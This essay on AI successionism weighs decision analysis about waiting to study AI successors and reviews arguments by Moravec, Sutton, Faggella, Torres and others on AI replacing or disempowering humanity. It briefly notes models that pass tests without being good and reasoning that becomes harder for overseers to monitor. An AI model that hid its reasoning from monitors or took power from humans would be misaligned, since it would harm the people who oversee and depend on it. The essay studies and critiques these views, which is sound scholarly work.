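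Now suppose that developers train the successors on the tests until bad ones also pass 90 per cent of the time. Passing is then no evidence that a successor is good, and the pessimist should stay at 10 per cent however many tests the successors pass. This is the practical problem with the method that improved Claude's results on one test without improving them elsewhere. A person who starts at zero will stay there whatever the evidence, because no finite result can raise a probability of zero. "Until shown otherwise" is a reasonable condition only if the person can describe evidence that would change their mind.

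### Acting now or waiting to learn

People can be cautious without being gloomy. Suppose a society could create a new kind of successor now. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its successors would be good, which would make the future worth 100. Otherwise the future would be worth 0, and nobody could reverse the decision. Acting now has an expected value of 60.

The society could instead wait and study until it knows what the successors would be like. If they would be good, it creates them, and the future is worth 95, because the delay loses some value. If they would be bad, it keeps its present way of life, which is worth 30. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 69 (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 30), which is better than acting now, even though the society thinks good successors are more likely than bad ones.

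Small changes to the example can reverse this result:

| Situation | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 69 |
| Waiting adds a 15 per cent risk of ruin | 60 | 59 |
| The society can undo a bad result and return to 30 | 72 | 69 |
| The study gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time | 60 | 59 |

In the second row, the society might destroy itself in a war while it waits, so it has only an 85 per cent chance of receiving the 69. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the added risk of ruin is below about 13 per cent. In the third row, the society learns by acting now and avoids the losses from delay. In the last row, the society studies possible successors but sometimes rejects good ones and creates bad ones. It would have to judge them correctly about 82 per cent of the time to justify the wait.

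A society's pessimism makes surprisingly little difference to some of these choices. In the original example, waiting is better for anyone who puts the chance of good successors below about 86 per cent, so an optimist at 80 per cent and a pessimist at 20 per cent should both wait. If a bad result is fully reversible, both should act at once. Pessimism matters more when delay is dangerous. With the added risk of ruin, people should wait if they put the chance below about 57 per cent and act if they put it higher. Whether to wait therefore depends mainly on whether people can undo a mistake and how much they lose by waiting.

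Real decisions are rarely as reversible as the one in the third row. Even if people could still stop bad successors, undoing the decision might mean killing them. If they were conscious and wanted to live, killing them would be a serious wrong, and the future after it would be worth less than the 30 the society started with. A small trial with a few beings in a confined place reduces the danger to everyone else, but undoing it might still mean killing those beings.

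Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. David Roden's impasse gives reason to doubt that people can learn enough about radically strange beings before any exist. Researchers can study existing AI models, but they may be losing one of their best methods, which is reading the reasoning that models write out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers keep making models more capable during the wait, their tests may become less accurate, and a study that was right 90 per cent of the time could fall below the 82 per cent needed to justify waiting. A delay is much more useful if capabilities stand still while researchers improve their tests than if both advance together.

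## Would it matter if other beings replaced humanity?

Suppose reliable tests showed that the AIs a society could build would be conscious, happy, kind and curious. The society would still have to decide whether those AIs should live alongside humanity or replace it. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Some supporters imagine a gentle handover from one generation to the next, while others would accept human extinction.

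### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early and influential statement of the view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people now inherit both genes from their parents and a rapidly growing culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. In his view, culture still depends on human bodies, but once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it will be able to evolve without us. Moravec calls this a "genetic takeover", after which our DNA will no longer have a role and our "own artificial progeny" will have usurped us.

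He welcomed the prospect. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he said the robots would not mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. He expected the change to come through the market, where people could refuse to buy at each stage. People would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious and talks like a pleasant person. The next model would add intelligence and lovingly explain to its owners why they should not do what they want to do.

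The comparison with children overlooks two differences. Children do not cause their parents' deaths, since parents would die anyway, and children are human, so the species continues. Moravec's appeal to the market overlooks that a series of voluntary purchases can have a result that no buyer chose. Someone who buys a cleaning robot agrees to have the house cleaned, but not to a world run by robots. By the third purchase, the buyer is dealing with a machine whose makers programmed it to seem caring, and its claim to be conscious is poor evidence that it is.

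Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
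3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four claims, but they are open to doubt. Countries that agreed about little else agreed to ban biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban. The most intelligent humans do not usually run countries, so power must depend on more than intelligence. Even if all four are true, it follows only that humans will lose power to AIs or to augmented humans, which could happen without anyone dying.

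Sutton also gives reasons to be proud of the change. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and now designed beings. He points out that parents produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers can understand their creations and alter them. Today's language models don't fit this description well, because developers train them and then have to investigate what they have made. That is why it came as a surprise that narrow training could make models misbehave more widely.

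Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that calling them family would not remove the worry. Nazis were human, he argued, but anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand power to it. When Sutton said he was open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad", Patel pointed out that Russians unhappy with the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of revolution they were joining. He suggested treating AIs as sensible parents treat children, by giving them good values such as honesty without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that people could agree on universal values, but said change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

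Some of his other remarks are hard to reconcile with that condition. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay in which a journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". But wiping out humanity would also kill people, hardly any of whom would have agreed to it. Sutton also asked whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who does the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but parents do restrain violent children, and societies imprison violent adults. So someone can reject the button and still want some control over beings that could do far more damage than any child.

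### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to be selective about what replaces it. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that humans would want it to take over. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026).

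Faggella's main criterion is consciousness. He suspects that nothing in the universe is rarer or more valuable than minds that can feel and that matter morally, and he compares consciousness to a flame that humanity carries. If AIs could carry that flame much further and feel forms of bliss that humans cannot imagine, he thinks people should consider letting them. He also wants the successor to keep expanding what he calls "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers that living things use to survive and develop.

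People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy on AI attended the symposium. They disagreed about what should happen to humanity. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, but expected only a select group to make it through the transformation. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and so, he reasoned, the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress whom Faggella called brave for coming, told the others that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing.

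The title of Faggella's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, implies that humanity should give way to any conscious beings. That seems too low a bar, since a conscious mind could be cruel or in permanent agony. Even a kind and happy newcomer would not obviously deserve to take anyone's place, just as having a second child gives a couple no reason to get rid of the first.

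Growth is also a difficult criterion to apply. If a successionist says that the most complex future is the best one, then on one standard mathematical definition of complexity, a universe of random noise would be better than any civilisation. That definition measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The results of a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list, while a million letters of literature contain patterns that make a shorter program possible. Faggella avoids this absurdity because he has not reduced potentia to a formula. But without a formula, people can only use potentia to choose between successors if they already agree on which powers matter.

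Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". But she does not want to keep humans exactly as they are. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are now changing what we pay attention to, so the species has always been changing. She therefore rejects the idea that people should use technology only to cure disease, not to augment themselves, a position she associates with Pope Leo XIV. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older view that humans have fixed traits "the naive version of humanism". Samuel wants a new humanism in which people ask directly what they want their species to become.

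In Bernard Williams's view, humans matter to humans but not to the universe. This explains why humans could reasonably resist being replaced, but it does not show that replacement would be worse overall. Conscious successors would matter to themselves too, and if the universe has no point of view on what is valuable, neither humans nor their successors can appeal to one.

### Two kinds of extinction

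Émile Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. An asteroid that killed everyone tomorrow would cause both. If posthumans or AIs replaced humanity, our extinction would be terminal but not final. People who say they oppose human extinction may therefore mean different things, and many successionists oppose only the final kind.

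In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the label makes support for replacing humanity look rarer than it is. Many people in the movements that Torres groups under TESCREAL reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to replace our biological species. They want those posthumans to be extensions of themselves, such as people who have uploaded their minds or merged with machines.

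To a transhumanist, the difference between enhancement and replacement is the difference between living and dying. Maria gains a longer life if she replaces her brain a little at a time and remains Maria, but she is gone if an AI takes her place. The difference matters much less to a neighbour who doesn't want to upload or could never afford to. Suppose that one billion people become posthuman and the other seven billion die out. The billion may call this enhancement, but for everyone else it is replacement by strangers. The biologist's select group at the symposium shows that Torres has reason to worry about this.

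Torres's complaint is less convincing when everyone can take part and is free to refuse. If all eight billion people chose to change and survived the process, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone dying. Torres could still call that terminal extinction. But Toby Ord's definition of humanity includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, so under that definition humanity would have continued.

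Some public statements are too vague to classify. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took Musk to be saying that AI should replace our species, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found this terrifying. But a bootloader stays on the disk after handing over, so the comparison fits a future in which humans survive but lose power at least as well as one in which they vanish. In 2015 Musk opposed a takeover by digital minds, and according to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" for it.

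### Must new forms of life eliminate old ones?

In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) calls the common assumption that humans must disappear if AI is the next step in evolution a mistake about biology. He was replying to the critic Adam Kirsch, who had compared transhumanists with environmental thinkers who would welcome human extinction, saying that both look forward to "a world without us".

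Ćirković's examples from the history of life show that evolution can produce new forms of life without eliminating the old ones. Microbes that live without oxygen survived the rise of microbes that use it. The evolution of complex cells gave bacteria more places to live. Species that reproduce without sex did not have to die out when sexual reproduction appeared, and birds diversified alongside mammals, often in the same ecosystems.

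But these examples all concern groups containing a huge number of species. Humanity is a single species, and most species that have ever lived are extinct, including our nearest relatives. Several other kinds of human, such as the Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago. Only ours remains, though many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Researchers disagree about how far our ancestors were responsible for the others' extinction.

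A form of life can also survive but lose a great deal. As oxygen spread, many older microbes survived only in places it could not reach, such as deep mud and, later, animal guts. Chimpanzees still exist, but their future depends largely on what humans do to their forests. If humans ended up in a similar position, Ćirković would be right that a new form of life need not eliminate an older one, but few people would find that reassuring.

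The analogy also fails because AIs could act on purpose, which makes the biological record a poor guide to how they would treat humans. No mammal ever had the means to exterminate bacteria, or a plan to do so. A superintelligence might have both the means and a reason to exterminate humans, or it might deliberately protect them, as people protect some endangered animals.

Ćirković is too quick to blame the fear of AI on this mistake about evolution. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares when he calls the step from "AI comes next" to "AI will exterminate us" unsupported nonsense. The step is a bad one, but their main argument, that nobody can predict what goals a powerful AI will have, does not depend on it. An opponent has to dispute that claim about AI, and the example of bacteria does little to refute it.

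He is more persuasive about what transhumanists hope for. He says most of them do not regard the extinction of ordinary humans as necessary, unavoidable or desirable, and adds that human values could outlast the human form. But he insists that the only real alternatives are transhumanism and antihumanism. He thinks Kirsch's wish to keep humanity roughly as it is would fail, because evolution will continue whatever people want and a society of unenhanced humans might not survive a fanatic armed with weapons that already exist. The danger from weapons is real, but if old forms of life can persist alongside new ones, some people could remain as they are while others change.

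### Why the idea is attractive

Some critics focus more on why intelligent people believe successionism than on whether it is true. They suggest that it relieves a painful tension for many people who build AI, who know the arguments that AI could kill everyone but also want to think well of themselves. It may also comfort people who are sad that machines may soon surpass them at everything they are proud of, or who are afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. If replacement is a noble stage in cosmic evolution, the builders are heroes and nobody needs to grieve. The belief could therefore spread because it makes people feel better, whether or not it is true.

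This explanation may well fit some people, but one could explain the fear of AI in a similar way. People may enjoy believing that they know a terrible secret. Those who are nearly certain of doom are also hurt less by further bad news, and need not feel that everything depends on them. If such explanations discredited a belief, they would discredit both sides. At most, they are a reason to check an argument more carefully when its conclusion is flattering.

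Some successionist arguments also have little to do with comforting AI developers. Suppose humans are likely to discover many cheap ways to destroy civilisation, with or without AI. Building a powerful AI might then be the best chance of keeping any intelligence alive in the solar system. This argument appeals to people who have never worked in the AI industry. It could fail if humans are safer than it assumes or if the surviving AI would be worthless, but neither depends on whether the argument is useful to AI companies.

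### Preferring our own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes replacement because she would prefer a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets to one that belonged to a very advanced and well-aligned AI. She would prefer it even if it came more slowly and contained less value by some objective measure. She accepts that humans may change through the kind of process by which apes evolved into us. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

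The story is effective partly because it combines two wrongs, forced sterilisation and replacement by another species. Sterilising the chimpanzees against their will would be objectionable even if their replacements were a cleverer breed of chimpanzee. We can isolate loyalty to one's own kind by imagining that the chimpanzees become so fond of the llamas that they freely stop having young. Many readers would still find this sad, but it would no longer be an injustice.

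Robin Hanson would object to the comparison because he counts AIs as our "mind children". Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas llamas learned nothing from chimpanzees. Some successionists reply instead that the humans of ten thousand years from now will be as foreign to us as the AIs of that time. That may be true, but it gives people no reason to feel less loyalty to their own children and grandchildren, who would be the first generations affected.

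Panickssery concedes that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. So she prefers human descendants to good AIs, and good AIs to an empty universe. Faggella shares the second preference, but he and Panickssery disagree over whether an AI could be so much better than our descendants that people should choose it over them.

Her preference need not be arbitrary, because people often value things without being able to list everything that makes them valuable. If someone offered to replace a forest with artificial plants that were greener and more varied, and attracted more birds, people who love the forest might refuse because they suspect that their list of its good qualities is incomplete. They have even more reason to be careful with human life, which is more complicated and which nobody could restore.

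But artificial plants make the choice too easy. A fairer comparison would be a living forest with taller trees, more species and no biting insects. Many people would be delighted if such a forest existed, and might let it replace some poorer forests, but few would want it to replace every forest on Earth. Someone with the same attitude toward humanity could support creating wonderful new beings, but not giving up humanity for them.

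Another defence of loyalty is that people are entitled to protect themselves and their families without first proving that their matter could not be put to better use. This seems right, but AI developers could claim the same freedom to pursue their own goals, and so could AIs. The entitlement therefore needs limits. If it covers only people's lives, homes and political institutions, it gives humanity a good reason to resist being removed from Earth but no special claim to other galaxies.

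The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a different challenge to loyalty in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. He asks whether superhuman beings might deserve priority over us, as we deserve priority over frogs. A being might, for example, simply have far more of whatever makes human lives valuable. This possibility conflicts with the usual assumption that nothing can matter more than a human being, which is reflected in philosophers' description of humans as having "full moral status".

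Humans might be able to accept superhumans merely having priority in a rescue. But people don't only rescue humans before frogs. They also drain ponds where frogs live to build houses, and anyone who approves of that must explain why superhumans could not do the same to us. One possible explanation is that humans, unlike frogs, can understand a proposal to sacrifice them and refuse it. If this ability gives them a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, that right protects them however much the others matter. People who lack this ability, such as infants, would need to be protected on other grounds.

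Some disagreements that seem to be about loyalty may really be about how fast change should happen. In the discussion of *There are two moral worldviews*, one participant suggests that people differ in their "comfortable speed" of change. This speed affects how much risk they would take to advance, how much agreement they would require before allowing genetic editing, uploading or AI, and how well they think people who lag behind should be able to live. Two people with different comfortable speeds could look forward to the same strange descendants if one expected them in ten thousand years and the other in fifty.

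### Losing control without dying out

Humans might also survive but lose control of the future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. He expected a superintelligence to rule everyone permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it far better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Ruxandra Teslo had found such views common there. She objects that even these optimistic futures leave little room for human self-determination.

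Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing the future to AIs that would pursue what is good, even if the results seemed alien to us. One argument is that the future is likely to fall far short of the best possible one without them, so the AIs would only have to improve on that likely outcome. Another is that human values will change greatly over long periods whether or not AIs take charge. A third is that people might agree to let present human values govern the nearby region of space, while the AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible.

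Under such a deal, the AIs could leave the whole Earth to humans and give up almost nothing, even within the solar system, because the planet receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. The deal would also answer much of Teslo's objection, if humans really did govern their own region. But it would rest on a promise from the AIs that humans could not enforce.

Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that whether human disempowerment is a catastrophe depends partly on what the AIs go on to create. Suppose AIs take power, treat humans well and fill the galaxies with flourishing lives. Humans will have lost something important, but the future might not be an existential catastrophe, because most of its potential would be realised. If the AIs treat humans equally well but fill the galaxies with worthless machinery, nearly all of that potential is lost. The value of what the AIs create does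 not settle whether they were entitled to take power, just as stealing money is still theft if the thief gives it to a hospital.

### Four cases

The following four cases separate the main disagreements. In each, the successors are conscious, happy and kind to one another, and their civilisation lasts a very long time.

- **Gradual enhancement.** Over several centuries, people change themselves and their children until nobody is biologically human.
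- **Coexistence.** AIs settle space, while humans continue to live on Earth under their own governments.
- **Voluntary dying out.** People stop having children, the last human dies of old age and AIs inherit the world.
- **Killing.** The successors kill everyone and take the world for themselves.

People may judge these cases by the total value of the lives they contain, by whether existing people share in the change, by whether our own kind continues, or by whether anyone acts without consent. Most people care about more than one of these, but considering each separately makes its implications clearer.

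| Case | Total value | Sharing in the change | Continuing our kind | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | Good | Good if open to everyone | Good if the descendants still seem like ours | Acceptable if free |
| Coexistence | Good | Good if people may also enhance themselves | Good | Acceptable |
| Voluntary dying out | Good | A missed opportunity | Bad | Acceptable if free |
| Killing | Good if the successors' gains outweigh the deaths | Bad | Bad | Wrong |

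Values conflict most sharply in the killing case. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, killing them destroys 320 billion years of life. A population of a trillion successors would live that many years in about four months. Someone who cared only about total value would accept the killing if there were no other way to bring those successors about. No discovery about the successors would settle this person's disagreement with someone who thinks that killing the innocent is wrong regardless of the benefits.

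In practice, people who count only total value and people who don't might still oppose the same takeover. If AIs can leave the Earth to humans while giving up almost nothing, coexistence would allow nearly as many successors as killing humans would, and it would avoid eight billion deaths. Its total value may even be higher. To prefer killing, a person who counts only total value would have to believe that humans were dangerous, or that the Earth's resources mattered far more than they seem to.

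If humanity died out because people chose not to have children, nobody would die early, and the children they didn't have would never exist to miss anything. A person who cares only about consent would have no complaint, but Panickssery would still regret the outcome out of loyalty. This too is a disagreement about values, since both could know exactly what happened.

It would be hard, however, for a whole species to die out voluntarily. Suppose that nine people in ten stop having children, but the remaining 800 million have enough to double their numbers every 50 years. If their descendants do the same, the population will be back at eight billion within about 170 years. Humanity would disappear only if almost everyone chose not to have children, including the children of those who did have them. If humans ever seemed to be dying out by choice, people would have good reason to ask whether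 something was making it hard to raise children, or whether companies were selling artificial companions designed to be more appealing than human partners.

Coexistence is acceptable by all four measures, so most of the argument about it is about facts. Ćirković expects coexistence partly because older forms of life have survived alongside newer ones, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to kill us. Gradual enhancement also raises questions of fact, such as whether an uploaded person survives the process and how many people could afford it. But the people in that case could know all the facts and still disagree about whether their great-grandchildren were the same kind of being as they were.

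Successionists such as Sutton would find it difficult to obtain the consent they require. Most people surveyed by Coleman and colleagues said human extinction would be bad, although they might have answered differently if they had imagined a happy civilisation of AIs taking over. If replacement meant killing people, even a large majority in favour would not be enough, because those who voted for it cannot give up the lives of those who voted against it.
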